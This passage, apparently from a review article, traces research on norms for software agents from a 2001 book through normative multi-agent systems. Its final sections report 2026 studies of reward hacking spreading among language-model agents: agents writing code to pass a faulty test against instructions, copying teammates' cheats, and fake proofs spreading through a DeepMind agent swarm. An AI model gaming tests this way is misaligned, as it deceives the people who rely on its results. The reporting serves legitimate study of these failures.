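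Dellarocas and Klein leave failures of the service itself to future work. They also accept that survivalists will sometimes do better. For example, a subcontractor that turns down a job because the award came too late can solve the problem fastest by telling the contractor directly.

In Dignum and colleagues' model, a contract can name third parties to check whether the other parties keep to it and to sanction those that don't. A kind of "meta"-contract binds these monitors and makes their duties explicit. But somebody then has to enforce the meta-contract, and any monitor added to do so would also need monitoring.

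The society still has to trust someone. Dignum and colleagues usually give the roles that keep a society running, such as the registrar that records who is trading, to agents that all the members trust, and suggest that an outside party could fill these roles. Their model also lets a designer declare two roles incompatible, so that a banker can't also be a seller, for example. A similar rule could remove a conflict of interest by keeping monitors out of the market they supervise, but a trader could still bribe them.

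### Programs in human organisations

Exile punishes a program, but its owner may simply send another. Chapter 6 comes from organisational semiotics, the study of how organisations create and use signs, where "agent" traditionally means a person or group that takes responsibility for its actions. Liu and Dix (1997), in *Norm Governed Agents In CSCW*, apply this approach to software that helps people work together. They argue that people can delegate duties to a program but not liability, just as a government can delegate functions to an embassy but still answers for what the ambassador does. In the marketplace, this would make the owner answerable when a seller's program lies about its stock.

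Before delegating a task, the owner has to state the norms that apply to it. Liu and Dix list five types:

- Perceptual norms concern how people receive signals through their senses.
- Cognitive norms concern how people interpret what they perceive, using the knowledge and beliefs of their culture.
- Evaluative norms help explain people's beliefs, values and objectives.
- Behavioural norms govern what people do.
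- Denotative norms guide the choice of signs, such as which colour stands for happiness.

Most business rules are behavioural. Liu and Dix write these down as a condition together with a deontic operator.

Software can miss much of a norm, as email shows. A mail program delivers a message in the same way to everyone under "To" and "Cc", but people under "To" usually feel more obliged to reply. The program's designer did build in one norm, by having it remove the "Bcc" line so that the other recipients can't see who received a blind copy. Other systems go further. An email filter carries out one user's preferences, while workflow software carries out the rules of a whole organisation and might, for example, pass an expense claim from employee to manager to finance department.

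Liu and Dix ask whether such programs understand norms or only obey orders. A human stockbroker also follows a client's orders, but the client expects the broker to use discretion, which requires understanding. The programs Liu and Dix describe follow fixed rules, so they fall well short of Conte and Castelfranchi's normative agent. *Norm-based agency for designing collaborative information systems* (2001) develops the approach into a design method and illustrates it with an insurance claim.

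### From software societies to human ones

Chapter 5 concerns artificial societies. Chapter 6 applies ideas about human organisations to software design, and chapter 9, on home health care, also has a practical setting. Chapters 7 and 8 treat institutions and common norms more generally.

In chapter 10, Billari and Micheli examine people's social norms about demographic events such as births and marriages. Agent-based models in demography use simulated agents to represent members of a real population. Unlike the designer of a marketplace, who can choose its rules and then worry about enforcement, a demographer has to find out which norms people already hold. A simulation that produces orderly behaviour is of little use if real people marry or have children at different ages than the simulated agents do.

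## How was the book received, and what became of its ideas?

Bruce Edmonds of Manchester Metropolitan University reviewed the book for the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* in 2005. At the time, most people who built agents or social simulations gave each agent a numerical measure of success and had it choose the action that scored best. Edmonds presented norms as one of the main alternatives to this approach. He recommended the book to anyone who wanted a thorough exploration of how norms might form, spread and affect an agent, and thought most of it applied well beyond software.

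He also thought writing about software helped the contributors. They could consider norms that no human society has, and they did not have to work within the long philosophical tradition on rights and obligations. They also paid more attention than philosophers usually do to whether a mechanism was feasible.

Edmonds was less happy with the logic. The contributors prove nothing with their deontic formulas, and he didn't think the formulas made the prose more precise. He doubted that even someone programming an agent would want the detail, because the plain English descriptions are adequate. He also warned that readers who wanted to know how good the various mechanisms are would be "somewhat disappointed". He thought this was largely because such work was still in progress in the field, and he invited readers to join in.

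### How much had anyone tested?

The warning was fair, although the book does contain a simulation of a norm's effects. In chapter 3, Mohamed and Huhns measured how quickly cars travel when some drivers clear mattresses off the road. They compared benevolence only with its absence, so a designer can't use their results to choose between helpful agents, fines and a reputation system.

Hollander and Wu surveyed the field ten years after the book appeared, in *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems* (2011). They cite the mattress simulation and conclude that benevolent agents do no worse than others and often improve the whole society's performance. Like the original figures, that conclusion concerns only the average over all cars.

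By then, experiments had shown that sanctions stabilise a norm only if their severity and the burden on the punisher fall within what Hollander and Wu call a "goldilocks zone". Agents won't punish if the burden is too great, and a penalty that is too light deters nobody. The right level also changes as the norm spreads, and the zone seems to depend entirely on the problem, so a fine that works in one simulated market may fail in another.

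Large gaps remained:

- Every study in the survey had at most two groups interacting at once, usually norm-followers and violators. An open marketplace may bring together many groups whose norms conflict.
- Sanctions are harder to apply when agents see only some of what others do. Nobody had tested networks in which agents also interact with only some of the others, as traders in a large market would.
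- Researchers had seldom studied internalisation, the process by which an agent comes to follow a norm from its own motives. In most models, an agent internalises a norm as soon as it acquires it.

The last gap matters most for Conte and Castelfranchi's idea of a normative agent. Hollander and Wu found few attempts to model how an agent internalises a norm. In one, Harko Verhagen of Stockholm University gave each agent one model of its own decisions and another of its group's decisions, and counted a norm as internalised when the two matched. This measures agreement with the group, but an agent might agree out of fear without internalising the norm.

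Hollander and Wu wrote that normative multi-agent systems were "still searching for their true application domain". Judging by their survey, Edmonds's complaint still largely held in 2011.

### Treating the organisation as an agent

Boella's later work put formulas to more use than Edmonds had seen in the book. In *Contracts in Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre attribute beliefs, desires and goals to an organisation and its norms. They credit this idea to Boella and Lesmo, citing their 2002 article "A game theoretic approach to norms" rather than chapter 4. The idea fits well with that chapter, in which an obligation involves an agent that watches and can punish, a watching role that the organisation takes on in the later model.

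An organisation has no mind, but its members can predict what it will do by treating it as though it had one. Its obligations are then simply its goals for other agents, a strategy that Boella and van der Torre call "Your wish is my command". They write O<sub>ao</sub>(x, s | Y) for the obligation of agent a towards organisation o to do x when Y holds, with sanction s for failing. The obligation exists if six conditions are met:

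1. When Y holds, o wants a to do x.
2. If Y holds and a doesn't do x, o wants to count this as a violation.
3. Other things being equal, o prefers that there be no violations.
4. If there is a violation, o wants to impose s.
5. Without a violation, o prefers not to impose s.
6. Agent a wants to avoid s.

In their example, a buyer has signed a contract to pay once the goods ship. The buyer can't check the shipment, so under the contract, a bill of lading, a document from a third party, counts as proof. The bill has arrived, and the buyer has to decide whether to pay.

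The buyer first works out how the organisation would respond. If the buyer pays, the organisation has no reason to act, and the buyer loses only the money. If the buyer doesn't pay, the organisation can either punish it, which goes against conditions 3 and 5 taken on their own, or ignore the default and leave its own enforcement goals unmet. Boella and van der Torre assume that the organisation cares more about enforcement, so it punishes. The buyer therefore pays if it minds the sanction more than losing the money.

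The conclusion depends on preferences that Boella and van der Torre chose, but the formulas do produce a prediction and show where enforcement could fail. If punishing became so burdensome that the organisation preferred to ignore defaults, the buyer would have no reason to pay. However, the model assumes that the organisation knows what the buyer has done, so it leaves out one of the main difficulties with sanctions, which is that a watcher can miss violations.

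### Contracts after Dellarocas

Boella and van der Torre cite Dellarocas's chapter in the book and take from it the contractual view of organisations. Dignum and colleagues also acknowledge Dellarocas, but cite the workshop version of 2000. In Dellarocas's societies, independently built agents organise themselves through the contracts they negotiate. Dignum and colleagues instead start with the goals of the society's owners, derive roles from those goals, and then use contracts to bind agents to the roles. They argue that businesses need stability and some predictability, which are hard to achieve if a society's behaviour emerges only from dealings between individual agents.

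Dignum and colleagues' example of a bicycle sale shows the limits of a contract between two agents. If the seller misses the deadline, the exchange is cancelled. If the buyer pays late, the price rises from €500 to €510. If the buyer doesn't pay the €510 either, the contract has no further clause, so the society has to apply its general norms, for example by expelling the buyer. Dignum and colleagues expect such gaps to be common because contracts need not be exhaustive.

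Boella and van der Torre reworked the late-payment case so that the buyer owes double only after the organisation has recognised the violation and applied the sanction. This makes the organisation's decision part of the contract, whereas Dignum and colleagues write the extra payment as a conditional obligation that a missed deadline triggers.

### A field with its own meetings

After the book was published, the study of norms for software agents became known as normative multi-agent systems and gained regular meetings. The *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005) record its first international symposium, held in Hatfield, England, in April 2005. Two of the book's contributors helped to run it. Boella chaired it with van der Torre and Verhagen, and Castelfranchi sat on the programme committee.

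The three chairs, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, then defined the field in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (2006). In their definition, agents in a normative multi-agent system can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms, and the system specifies how and how far they can change those norms. Shoham and Tennenholtz's social laws would not qualify, because a central authority guarantees compliance with them. The Rome group's food simulation would not qualify either, because its norm-followers can't choose to break the finder-keeper rule.

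Some of the symposium papers dealt with open systems. Paul Davidsson and Stefan Johansson compared types of artificial society and concluded that the more open a society is, the more it has to rely on the agents' owners and designers to make agents follow norms. In more closed societies, whoever runs the environment can do this. This is awkward for anyone running an open marketplace, who has no control over the owners and designers. Christian Hahn, Bettina Fley and Michael Florian proposed letting the agents in a marketplace activate institutions themselves while it runs.

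Hollander and Wu credit part of the field's later growth to two series of meetings, the COIN workshops (on coordination, organisations, institutions and norms) and the seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The first Dagstuhl seminar, in 2007, was meant to find common definitions and research problems. The second, in 2009, was about norms as a way of regulating both human and artificial systems. About forty specialists took part in the third, in 2012, and wrote the seven chapters of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues. Castelfranchi co-wrote its chapter on how norms spread and change. According to the opening chapter, researchers agreed to a fair degree on methods but still disagreed about which kinds of norm to use and how.

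### The editors turn to reputation

Both editors soon published on trust and reputation, which no chapter title in the 2001 book mentions. In *Reputation in Artificial Societies* (2002), Conte and Mario Paolucci distinguished image from reputation. An agent's image of a seller is its own opinion, while the seller's reputation is what agents believe others say about the seller. A trader can pass on a rumour that a seller cheats without believing or vouching for it. Conte and Paolucci had not needed this distinction in their 1998 simulation with Castelfranchi, where nobody lied, but in a real market, rumours that nobody vouches for could ruin an honest seller.

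Dellarocas turned to the economics of online markets. In 2003, he and Yannis Bakos compared online reputation with litigation as ways to make sellers deliver what they promise. A court can make a seller pay damages for a past breach, whereas a bad rating reduces the seller's future sales. A seller that plans to leave the market therefore has more reason to fear a lawsuit than a bad rating, if the buyer can find the seller and afford to sue.

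Conte kept working on norms, and in 2013 she published *Minding Norms: Mechanisms and Dynamics of Social Order in Agent Societies* with Giulia Andrighetto and Marco Campennì.

### Norms among agents in 2026

Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, cite *Minding Norms* and a 1998 paper that Conte wrote with Castelfranchi and Frank Dignum. Their paper proposes a research agenda and reports no experiments. They consider systems in which each program acts for a person or organisation that remains accountable for it. In their terms, values motivate an actor from within and norms from outside, and a system is in equilibrium when the two are aligned. If values and norms are misaligned, the organisation can revise its norms or the actors can reconsider their values.

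Ajmeri and colleagues point out that researchers usually measure compliance rates or the cost of enforcement, and have no metric for telling whether agents comply because they have internalised a norm or because they fear sanctions. In the CD marketplace, sellers who respect the honesty norm and sellers who only fear the fine would score the same on the usual measures until the fines stopped. Conte and Castelfranchi's prediction that violations spread faster among incentive-based agents than among normative ones depends on this difference. Ajmeri and colleagues also want models of the tipping points at which a slowly growing mismatch between values and norms turns into mass violation. They say nobody has yet formalised these tipping points.

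Experimenters have begun to study rule-breaking among agents built on large language models. The most extensive evidence comes from Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026). Reward hacking means earning credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 submissions. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. The instructions forbade writing code to pass the faulty test, so agents that did this were cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

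In the team experiments, agents could read a file of what their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The file labelled code that passed the tests as accepted and all other code as rejected. An honest solution that failed the faulty test would be listed as rejected and a cheat as accepted, which gave agents an incentive to break the rule. The table combines figures from Vaid with others from Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), a news report on the study.

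| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Alone | 7% |
| Alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% (30 of 68) |
| In a team, first round, before any record existed | 33% (133 of 408) |
| In a team, after seeing only legitimate work | 4% |
| In a team, after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After a reviewing AI had rejected almost every cheat | 34% (59 of 172) |

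Vaid traced the first-round figure to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that passing the visible tests was enough to get their code accepted. Agents working alone cheated at least as often when they read the same sentence, so the figure doesn't show that teamwork itself corrupts agents. The contrast between 4% and 94% is better evidence of contagion. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds after Vaid planted a violation, although warnings from agents that kept the rule limited the spread of cheating.

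Planting violations helps to distinguish agents that were influenced by them from agents that were already inclined to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an incident in which agents picked up exploits from a message board. They probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the messages influenced them.

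Vaid's results agree with the 2001 prediction that violations can spread fast, but they don't test it directly. Conte and Castelfranchi wrote about uncertain punishment, while Vaid varied what agents saw of one another's work and whether cheats were accepted. Losing credit for a cheat is also a milder penalty than a fine. If the agents had cared only about credit, the reviewer's rejections should have stopped nearly all of them from cheating, unless they expected honest code to do no better. Some may simply have copied what they saw.

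The prediction also compares two kinds of agent, and nobody knows which kind a language model is. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat, while other models were much more susceptible. A normative agent would behave like Claude Opus 5.5, but so would an agent whose training had rewarded it for reporting broken tests. Ajmeri and colleagues describe this gap in measurement.

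Agents that object to cheating may still be unable to stop it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how fake proofs spread through a shared library in a swarm of 100 Google DeepMind agents. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, according to the technology site tbreak. They audited the fakes, warned their peers, filed complaints and boycotted. But unlike the norm-followers in the Rome simulation, who could take a known cheater's food, they had no tools for enforcement, and the cheating continued.
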